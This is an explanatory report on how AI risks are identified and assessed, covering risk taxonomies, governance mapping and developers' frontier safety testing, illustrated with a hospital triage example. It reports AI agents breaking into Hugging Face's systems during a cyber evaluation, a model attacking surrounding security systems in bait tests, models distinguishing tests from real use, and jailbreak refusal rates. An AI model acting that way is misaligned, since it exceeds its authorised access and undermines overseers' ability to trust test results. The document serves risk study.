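# How to map AI risks and find the ones not yet recognised

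## What it means to assess a risk from AI

Assessing a risk from AI means finding out how artificial intelligence could cause harm, judging how likely and how severe each harm would be, and deciding which harms call for action. Companies do this before they release an AI model, regulators do it when they write rules, and some hospitals, banks and utilities do it before they hand a task to a machine. Most of the methods come from older fields, especially nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have spent decades estimating the chance of accidents. These methods only partly apply to AI, and many disagreements about AI risk start from this mismatch.

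### Three questions about any risk

Risk analysts still lean on a definition by two consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario, sᵢ, with a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

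R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

People often shorten this to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. In an invented example, a hospital lists two scenarios. One has a 1 in 10 chance each year of injuring a single patient, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a hundred. Both average 0.1 injuries a year, though a manager would prepare for them in quite different ways. Kaplan and Garrick instead sorted scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities, starting from the worst. This gives a curve showing the chance of at least a given amount of damage, and they took the whole curve to be the risk. In the hospital example, the yearly chance is 0.1% for a hundred injuries and 10.1% for one or more. Where analysts are also unsure how often a scenario occurs, the single curve becomes a family of curves, one for each degree of confidence.

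### From hazard to harm in one hospital

A hazard of an AI system is any property or use of it that could lead to harm. For example, suppose a hospital's emergency department relies on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots, which learns from large amounts of text) for triage, which means sorting arriving patients by urgency. The hazard here is under-triage, where the model sometimes ranks a seriously ill patient as less urgent than she is.

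A risk scenario is a chain of events from the hazard to a specific harm. For example, a sixty-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. An AI model processes her notes and assigns her the second-lowest of five urgency levels. The nurse, with thirty people waiting, accepts the ranking. Nobody finds her heart attack for three hours, and the harm is the lasting damage to her heart.

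The likelihood of that ending depends on the hospital's vulnerability, which has two parts. The first is exposure, the extent of contact with the hazard, which here depends on whether the model ranks every patient or only some and whether anyone checks it. The second is how badly a mistake would hurt, which depends on crowding and on the patients themselves. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, an evaluation of one such system, draws attention to the middle urgency levels, where most visits fall and where a small change in ranking can greatly change waiting time. If the same model were used in a quiet clinic with a nurse who double-checks it, the hazard would be the same but the risk would be much smaller. Kaplan and Garrick illustrated this with the ocean, which is a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to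 someone aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth.

Risk identification means finding and describing what could go wrong. The next step, risk estimation, means judging how likely and how severe it would be, in words, bands or numbers. A qualitative estimate describes the risk with an adjective such as "small" (Hoover Institution, 2025), while a quantitative estimate calculates the probability and consequences of each scenario.

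Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested AI triage in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* They gave seven language models the records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki and compared the models' rankings with those of the physicians on duty. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, DeepSeek scored highest on urgency, at 0.467, and GPT-5 Instant lowest, at 0.176. The models tended to rank patients as more urgent than the physicians had. On whom to admit, the models erred in different directions. GPT-5 Instant flagged fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted, while Qwen and DeepSeek produced three to five times as many false admissions as missed ones, so the hazard depends on which model the hospital buys. The researchers also excluded unusable answers, some of which named clinics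 that do not exist. These made up 9.6% of DeepSeek's cases, and a working hospital would still have to triage those patients.

The study compared models with physicians' decisions and did not follow the patients afterwards, so it does not estimate harm. Evidence from actual use is even more limited. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found only four studies of triage tools used with real patients in general practice and similar settings. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently. Pooling three of them gave an estimate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 92%, which gives almost no information, and the reviewers call the result exploratory. No study measured harm directly. In the Finnish study, the tool under-triaged 151 of 877 patients (17.2%), yet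 when the investigators reviewed 21 critical assessments individually, they found no case of compromised safety. A hospital that took 17.2% as its rate of injury would be badly wrong, and the correct rate is not yet known.

Risk evaluation then compares the estimate with a criterion to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Sometimes the criterion is a threshold, a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must act. The hospital might refuse any model that under-triages more patients than its own nurses do. This is fairer than demanding zero errors, since trained nurses also misjudge a substantial minority of cases. For Kaplan and Garrick, no risk is acceptable in isolation, because what one accepts is an option with its costs, benefits and risks.

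### Three families of risk, and the usual ways of finding them

A triage model is one application among thousands. For the wider picture, governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a recurring scientific survey of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They sort the risks into three families:

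- Malicious use covers fraud and other crime with AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable output and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- Systemic risks arise from widespread use across society and the economy. The survey treats two, the effects on jobs and the effects on people's ability to make their own informed choices. (EU law gives "systemic risk" a narrower meaning.)

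The hospital could face risks from all three families: the model could misrank a patient, an intruder could tamper with the records it uses, or nurses across the country could lose the skill of triage because they no longer practise it. The families are therefore just a convenient way to group risks, and the survey's scope is also a choice. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included.

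Bengio and colleagues describe risk management as a cycle of identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. They list seven practices for identification. The last column of the table applies each to the triage model.

| Practice | What people do | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty programme | Pay outsiders who find and report faults | Reward anyone who finds phrasing that makes the model misrank a patient |
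| Expert consultation | Ask specialists, users and affected communities | Interview triage nurses and patients |
| Fishbone diagram | Work back from an incident to its causes, as branches off a spine | Trace why the woman with the heart attack waited three hours |
| Forecasting | Predict events or trends from past and present data | Predict how many departments will use such models in three years |
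| Risk taxonomy | Sort risks into categories, which then serve as a checklist | Go through each category and ask whether it applies |
| Scenario planning | Develop plausible futures and follow how risks unfold in them | Write out a week in which the model fails during a flu epidemic |
| Threat modelling | Map how someone could exploit a system's weak points, or how it could fail | Work out who could alter the notes the model reads |

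Threat modelling and taxonomies are two of the most prominent practices for identifying AI risks, and the AI companies Meta and Anthropic both use threat modelling. The practices differ in the range of risks they can identify. A fishbone diagram needs an incident that has already happened, and a taxonomy contains only the risks somebody put into it. Scenario planning can cover a wider range, but there is less evidence to check it against. It is hard to tell how well any of these practices works, because few organisations report incidents or monitor results.

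### Why the methods of nuclear power and aviation fit poorly

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that calculated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. It used fault trees, which show how small failures combine, and event trees, which show what follows from them. The approach became a model for other dangerous industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why this approach works less well for AI.

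The reactor method requires engineers to list in advance how the machine may fail. A reactor has pumps and valves, and an older triage tool has a finite tree of questions, so an analyst with enough time could check every branch. No such list exists for a general-purpose language model. It may misread a dose, make up a clinic, follow an instruction hidden in a patient's notes, or fail in a way unlike any of these. All four field studies in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues examined tools that follow fixed rules, so the best real-world evidence on AI triage covers the kind of tool whose failures are easiest to list.

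People who assess AI risks also have few base rates, or records of how often a given kind of event has happened. To estimate how often a turbine breaks down, Kaplan and Garrick could combine data from one plant's operating years with data from similar plants. Flood modellers can check their predictions against flood records. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe that has never occurred, and, as Jackson and colleagues observe, waiting for the outcomes that would validate a model defeats its purpose. The problem is much less severe for everyday harms. Hospitals could count triage errors and the injuries that follow, though mostly they have not yet done so.

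AI also changes quickly, so an assessment of one version of a system may be out of date before a hospital finishes its trial of that version. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had to issue an update before the next edition was due. By the 2026 edition, AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

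Testing each new version has limited value because a model can behave differently in real use than in tests before release. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". In one experiment they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed much the same. Some models can also tell a test from real use. Assessment is still useful, but a clean test result is weaker evidence for a language model than for a valve.

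### Three ways a risk can go unrecognised

If the possible failures are endless, any list of them will leave some out. Critics of the 1975 reactor study worried about scenarios its team had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category for everything not yet imagined, and proposed to estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened so far. This category lets the total risk estimate include unimagined scenarios, but it doesn't identify them.

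Some risks are absent because nobody has named them. Bengio and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict whether safeguards will hold against these "unknown unknowns". A current example is impossible, because giving one would mean naming the risk.

Other risks have already been named, but decision-makers leave them out. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake there. Whoever put it there knew about the danger. Unequal treatment of patients is a risk of this kind in AI triage. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, an assessment of language models in emergency departments, has the problem in its title. Yet none of the four field studies checked whether its tool was less accurate for some groups of patients, even though three of them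 had recorded age and sex. AI companies also give less attention to unlawful surveillance and fake intimate images than to weapons and cyberattacks in the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks.

A third group of risks appears only when known ones combine. Suppose that each of three neighbouring hospitals has a 1 in 100 chance that its triage model fails on a given day (again an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million, so patients can almost always go to a neighbouring hospital. If all three rent the same model and a single fault disables it everywhere, that chance rises to 1 in 100. Every hospital may have "model failure" on its list and still miss this risk. Such a shared failure is plausible because a small number of models already underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. According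 to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, and leaving out interactions can make a risk look smaller or larger than it is.

### Where researchers start, and what divides them

Researchers take six approaches to mapping AI risks. Some catalogue risks that others have already described, as the MIT AI Risk Repository does. AI developers and government institutes test models for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon. Risk modellers trace each step from a capability to a harm and try to quantify it. Foresight specialists look for early signs and question panels of experts, hoping to find risks that are not yet on any list. Others start from a sector such as finance or the power grid, find its weak points and ask how AI could affect them. Advocates of resilience doubt that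 anyone can foresee particular harms well enough, and prefer to prepare society to absorb many kinds of shock. These groups disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probability of an unprecedented harm, whether past assessments foresaw what then happened, and how an assessment changes when economists, security specialists and policy experts take part.

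## Cataloguing the risks already described

A risk catalogue collects what researchers, companies and governments have written about possible harms from AI and sorts it under common headings. One reason to make a catalogue is that people use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk, a confusion psychologists call the "jingle-jangle fallacies". *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance.

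Suppose two hospitals each report that they have checked their triage model for privacy risks. One tried to make the model reveal other patients' notes, and the other asked who outside the hospital could demand to see them. A regulator who sees "privacy risks" in both reports may conclude that the hospitals did the same work. With a shared list of specific risks, the regulator could see that they had checked different ones, and the hospitals could split the remaining work between them.

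A team that adopted someone else's framework unchanged to avoid the confusion would probably miss many risks. Slattery and colleagues compared 74 published frameworks with their own list of 24 kinds of risk. The average framework covered eight of them, the narrowest covered one and the broadest covered 20. Some of these frameworks are narrow on purpose, covering only language models or only groups of interacting AI systems. Still, an assessor can't tell what a framework omits without comparing it with a longer list.

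### Building the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of frameworks that classify AI risks, and of the risks in them, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. In April 2024 they searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, using Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven servers that host papers before peer review. A record had to contain a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They also followed references and citations and asked experts to suggest missing documents, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

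The team screened 7,945 of these records and left 9,343 unscreened. They used software that learns from each accept-or-reject decision and moves likely matches up the queue, and they stopped when, among other conditions, 50 records in a row proved irrelevant. This method nearly missed one of four key papers the team had picked in advance as a check, because a software fault had placed it several thousand records down the queue. When they switched to a different ranking model, the paper appeared within the first two records. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from experts.

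Five researchers then copied each risk word for word into a database, with its page number, so that users can trace any entry to its source. The first public version, in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 frameworks. By March 2026, the database held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. People suggested the 31 additional frameworks by answering the team's requests or filling in a form on its website. Including the nine early suggestions, recommendations supplied 40 of the 74 documents, while the database search supplied fewer than a third. The later growth therefore depends on who knows about the project and chooses to contact the team.

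The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose a published classification that suits their purpose reasonably well and try to place the extracted risks in it. They look for themes among the risks that don't fit, then add or redefine categories to make room for them. They repeat this until the categories can hold all the relevant risks. This is quicker than creating categories from scratch, but, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, the initial classification shapes how researchers read everything else.

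### Coding one risk by cause and by domain

The team needed two classifications because some frameworks describe how a risk arises and others describe what harm it does. For causes, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had sorted the ways an AI system might become dangerous. After three rounds of revision it had turned into three questions:

- **Entity:** does a decision or action by a human cause the risk, or one by an AI system?
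- **Intent:** is the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before deployment or after it, when end users and not just developers are using the product?

Each question also allows the answer "other", for risks that arise between humans and AI or that a document describes too vaguely to classify. For harms, the team began with the six areas in a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. The risks that most often did not fit these areas concerned the safety failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. The revised version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

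| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
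| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; increased inequality and decline in employment quality; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

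A framework might word the hospital's main worry as "the triage model ranks a seriously ill patient as less urgent than she is". The entity is the AI system, the intent is unintentional, the timing is post-deployment, and the subdomain is lack of capability or robustness. This combination of entity, intent and timing accounts for 14% of the risks in the database. Only deliberate human action after deployment is more common, at 18%.

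If another framework lists the risk as "nurses accept the model's ranking without checking it", the entity becomes human and the subdomain becomes overreliance and unsafe use. If a third lists it as "the model under-ranks women more often than men", the subdomain becomes unequal performance across groups. All three could describe the same patient on the same night. The coders follow each document's wording rather than guess at its intended meaning, so the label depends on which part of the chain of events the document describes. Where several subdomains apply, they choose the most relevant one.

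Someone who looks up only one subdomain will therefore miss part of the scenario. The labels also rest mostly on one person's judgement, because a single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels. They left about 13% of the entries without a domain because those entries lacked enough detail or did not describe a risk.

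### Systemic risks and reported incidents

The Repository treats a wrong triage ranking and the collapse of a financial system as the same kind of entry. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) covers only harms that could affect whole societies or economies. It takes its definition from the EU's AI Act, which counts a risk as systemic if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society. Its search terms were broader and covered AI of any kind.

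The search returned 1,781 documents. After removing duplicates, three researchers independently screened the remaining 1,452, checked 112 closely, and kept 86. From these they drew 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

They also listed 50 sources, or factors that cause or contribute to such harms, and this list may be more useful to an assessor. One source is "algorithmic monoculture", the dominance of a few AI models that could all fail together. An assessor who worked through the list would find this shared failure, which the three neighbouring hospitals could each miss.

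Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics discuss and did not judge whether any of it is plausible. Their alphabetical list of categories includes both AI systems capable of suffering and job losses. This first version is based on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, with more thorough coding still to follow. The result also depends heavily on search terms. In a trial of two sets of terms, 13% of the results were relevant with one set and 25% with the other. The search would have missed a paper on nurses across a country losing the skill of triage unless the paper contained a phrase such as "societal harm" or "systemic risk".

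Incident databases record actual events rather than predicted ones. The AIAAIC repository, for example, holds more than 2,200 incidents reported in the media. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) traces many general AI risk taxonomies to the need to label incidents like these. Li and colleagues (2025) built their taxonomy from 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), they sorted each incident by the type of harm, how it happened and who experienced it. The update also added a report by Stanley and Lettie, who analysed 135 incidents involving chatbots and linked the risks to measures against them.

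Slattery and colleagues cite a case under privacy that shows what such sorting involves. Samsung employees used ChatGPT for help with coding and accidentally passed confidential material to OpenAI. The harm was a loss of confidential intellectual property, it came from ordinary use rather than an attack, and Samsung suffered it. The case shows an assessor that the whole chain from hazard to harm has occurred, which a prediction can't show, however many frameworks repeat it.

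An incident database cannot give a base rate, because nobody knows how many uses of generative AI went well for each of the 499 reported failures, or how many failures went unreported. Journalists also have to notice a harm and connect it to AI. If no one at the hospital links the three-hour wait to the model's ranking, the woman's heart attack will not be recorded. Systemic harms are even harder to capture because, as Uuk and colleagues observe, they usually build up gradually and seldom have a single source. A catastrophe that has never happened can appear only in a catalogue of predictions. For this reason, records of incidents and predictions are best kept apart, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the Repository, publishes its incident tracker as a separate dataset.

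### Laying the list over laws and policies

Researchers can compare other documents with a list of risks to see what those documents leave out. The Initiative did this with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In April 2026, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced, they published a mapping of more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents from AGORA, CSET's AI governance archive. A language model rated how well each document covered each of the 24 subdomains.

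The subdomains that the fewest documents covered were AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralisation, and environmental harm. The most documents covered security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and transparency. The high rank of governance failure should be disregarded, because the Initiative warned on an older version of its dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, that the language model misunderstands the term. On the newer page, the Initiative still reports that the model overstates the coverage of documents that contain governance-related language.

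The checks on the ratings are limited so far. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot on an earlier set of over 950 documents, in which the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The Initiative says in *The MIT AI Governance Map* that a systematic validation study is still under way. The broad ranking is probably more reliable than any single rating, and the Initiative asks readers to treat the scores as indicative.

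AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in research frameworks as well as in governance documents. Slattery and colleagues found them in only 3% and 7% of the frameworks, so lawmakers may be waiting for researchers. By contrast, more than 75% of the frameworks discuss the socioeconomic and environmental domain, yet three of its six subdomains are among the five that governance documents cover least. Lawmakers seem to have neglected risks here that researchers have already identified. The comparison is loose, because a framework counts towards the 75% if it mentions any of the six subdomains.

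There are also more innocent explanations for the gaps in coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that some topics are newer to policy debate, lack existing legal or technical tools, or do not match concepts that regulators already use. AGORA consists mainly of English-language US government documents, most of them federal, so it is weak evidence about Europe or China. It also includes only documents that directly address AI, so it would omit a general competition law that might restrain a dominant AI company, or a general pollution law that might apply to a data centre. The real gaps for power centralisation and environmental harm could therefore be much smaller than the mapped ones.

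A governance instrument can cover a risk without protecting anyone from it. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 prominent instruments against 29 risks, and gives the lowest score above zero when an instrument merely acknowledges a risk. A hospital regulator could apply the same distinction to the triage model by asking whether any rule requires someone to count under-triaged patients.

### Overlap, frequency and risks nobody has published

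The Repository's 1,725 entries cover far fewer distinct risks. The team counts both categories and subcategories, so "privacy risks" and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are two entries. Frameworks also repeat one another. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) matches the leakage of personal data to seven outside frameworks, including ones from IBM and the US standards agency NIST that the Repository also draws on. The total also depends on how finely authors divide their material. Nine frameworks included in April 2025 added about 600 new categories, while another nine included in December added about 200.

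Slattery and colleagues hope their review will reduce duplication among new taxonomies. Their database still lists equivalent risks as separate entries, because the team copied each one as it appeared in its source. Most duplicates fall within the same subdomain. The overlap therefore matters little to someone who uses the 24 subdomains as a checklist, but it would mislead anyone who took the number of entries as a measure of how dangerous AI is.

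Frequency of mention is also a poor measure of importance. AI welfare appears in only two of the 74 documents and privacy in many, but these counts do not show how serious either risk is. Authors copy from one another, and some groups publish several times, so one team's view can look like a consensus. Weidinger and her colleagues account for three of the 74 documents, and one of their taxonomies was also the starting point for the seven domains. Slattery and colleagues do not claim that frequency measures importance. Their database records neither likelihood nor severity, and they call for research on both. The Initiative has since run a separate Delphi study (a survey in several rounds), in which 272 experts judged the importance of all 24 subdomains.

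A hospital's more immediate problem is working out which entries apply to it. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) argues that taxonomies offer little or no guidance on this. An invented fact matters a great deal in a summary of a legal contract but may not matter at all in a list of story ideas. The paper proposes starting from the use, then looking separately at the setting, the data, the model and the instructions given to it. If the hospital later moves the same model from triage to writing discharge letters, it can keep what it learned about the model and reassess only the use and the setting.

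After a taxonomy lists a relevant risk, someone still has to test whether a given system poses it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, complain that nearly all taxonomies only name risks. They illustrate such testing with published results for a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Testers placed personal email addresses in the text given to the model and measured how often it later disclosed them. It did so in 0% of trials when they gave it no example of disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. A hospital that ran only the first test would have missed the risk. The example shows how much testing a listed risk can still need, although the figures describe an old model and Eticas, which sells audits, keeps most of its other severity thresholds private.

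The Repository is based on a review of publications, so it cannot contain a risk that nobody has published. It also omits some published risks, because its rules exclude frameworks that are not in English or that cover only one sector. A detailed list of the ways emergency triage can fail, for example, would not qualify. Slattery and colleagues advise users in narrow fields such as medical diagnostics to consult specialised taxonomies as well.

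The team's broader reply is that it keeps the Repository up to date. It reviews proposed documents twice a year and logs each version with its date, so outsiders can also check whether a harm was in the catalogue before it occurred. Regular updates shorten the delay between publication and listing, but they cannot add risks that no one has yet described.

Slattery and colleagues also expect new risks to emerge where the existing domains meet, for example when language models control robots. An assessor could look for such risks by going through the 276 pairs that the 24 subdomains form and asking what each would mean in a particular hospital. Most pairs would yield nothing of interest, but combining security attacks with overreliance gives a scenario in which an intruder alters patients' notes and the nurses, who have stopped checking the model's rankings, fail to notice for days. The database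 does not record interactions between risks, so the assessor would have to work out this scenario. The method would also miss any hazard that belongs to none of the 24 subdomains.

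## Testing models against a short list of severe risks

Most leading AI developers work from a much shorter list than the MIT repository. They choose a few risks severe enough to justify delaying a product, set a threshold for each, test new models against it and base safeguards on the results. Sixteen developers committed to this approach at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many have since published their rules as "frontier safety frameworks". OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

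One argument for a short list is that testing a risk properly takes too much work for any company to do it for every entry in a catalogue. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much work went into testing for a single danger, chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic ran automated tests on known viruses and on the design of new biological sequences, and a partner company had already given one of these tests to 57 human specialists. Panels of experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help. In a separate exercise, five biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease.

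A short list also lets a developer act before the first catastrophe, because the developer can test what a model can do. If the developer has published its threshold in advance, outsiders can check whether it kept to its own rule.

### What the levels mean

OpenAI grades a model's cybersecurity capability as High or Critical. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

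| Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
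| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons, so that a well-funded team would not need to recruit one |

Other companies set their thresholds differently. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared company policies in force in 2025. One of the start-up Magic's criteria was a tenfold fall in what it costs a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta started from outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully updated corporate network, and worked back to the capabilities that would make them possible. At that time xAI had no cyber threshold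 and relied on training its model to refuse harmful requests.

### A full cycle: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has designated Critical in cybersecurity. The assessment covers two threat scenarios. In the first, a malicious person uses the model. For example, a criminal might tell it to lock a hospital's patient records for ransom, and it might find an unknown flaw in the staff's web browser and build an attack around it. In the second, nobody intends harm, but the model breaks into a system while doing an ordinary task. This could happen inside OpenAI during training as well as after release.

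OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. The company therefore built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this version than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

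On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical capability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had one. The published results do not quite establish this. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* had described a High model as one that can build working attacks on well-defended systems from unknown flaws, or help substantially with complex intrusions. The browser and operating-system results already fit that description. Critical requires success against many such systems with no human intervention, and the announcement gives only a few examples, some from expert-led tests. OpenAI may well be right to extrapolate. If it is wrong, the result is some delay and inconvenience, which is much less harmful than missing a Critical capability.

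The designation then determined the safeguards. To protect against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so much depends on the other safeguards. These include software that checks for misuse, stricter rules for suspicious accounts, and a rule that only a small group of testers can use the most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

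For the second scenario, OpenAI drew on an incident that summer, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and placed tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while it is in use, and can stop a task automatically.

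OpenAI judged that it had reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model, but it put no number on the residual risk and was still testing the safeguards against new attacks when it announced its decision. The result of zero came from one kind of bait in a simulated environment, and a model that ignores one kind may take another. OpenAI also expects the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work sometimes, which could include an engineer's attempt to repair the flaw in the hospital's browser.

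### A closer call: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5 is less clear-cut. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic has found it hard to be sure whether recent models pass CB-1, so it applies the matching protections as a precaution. For CB-2, it relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the CB-2 threshold. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 therefore matters for both models.

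On CB-1, most of that evidence points towards yes. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. It also scored just above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two long tasks about acquiring a virus. It did worse at designing DNA that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that this test shows whether a design would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop it.

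CB-2 depends more on expert judgement. Specialists who had planned attacks with the model rated its uplift, the increase in what someone can do because of AI. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. Users without the expertise to challenge such errors tended to carry them forward.

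The crop-disease exercise is harder to reconcile with a clear no. Each biologist worked with someone skilled in using language models, and two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model seems to have replaced some scarce expertise. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap, though the specialists noticed technical trade-offs that the model had missed. The exercise also tested only planning, whereas CB-2 covers the whole path to a working weapon and the replacement of world-leading experts.

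Anthropic had recently changed the wording of CB-2. The older version covered models that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the new version is strictly harder to reach. He argued that the lack of a brilliant virologist is only one of many barriers to a new weapon, and that a model that lowers the others is also dangerous. Given expert ratings of 2 and above, "no" would have been harder to defend under the old wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the change, along with a revised threshold for the automation of AI research.

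Anthropic found no CB-2 capability in Opus 5.5 but still gave it the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to other advanced models. For Mythos 5.1, it called the remaining risk from known types of weapon "low, but still not negligible".

### What the law requires developers to look for

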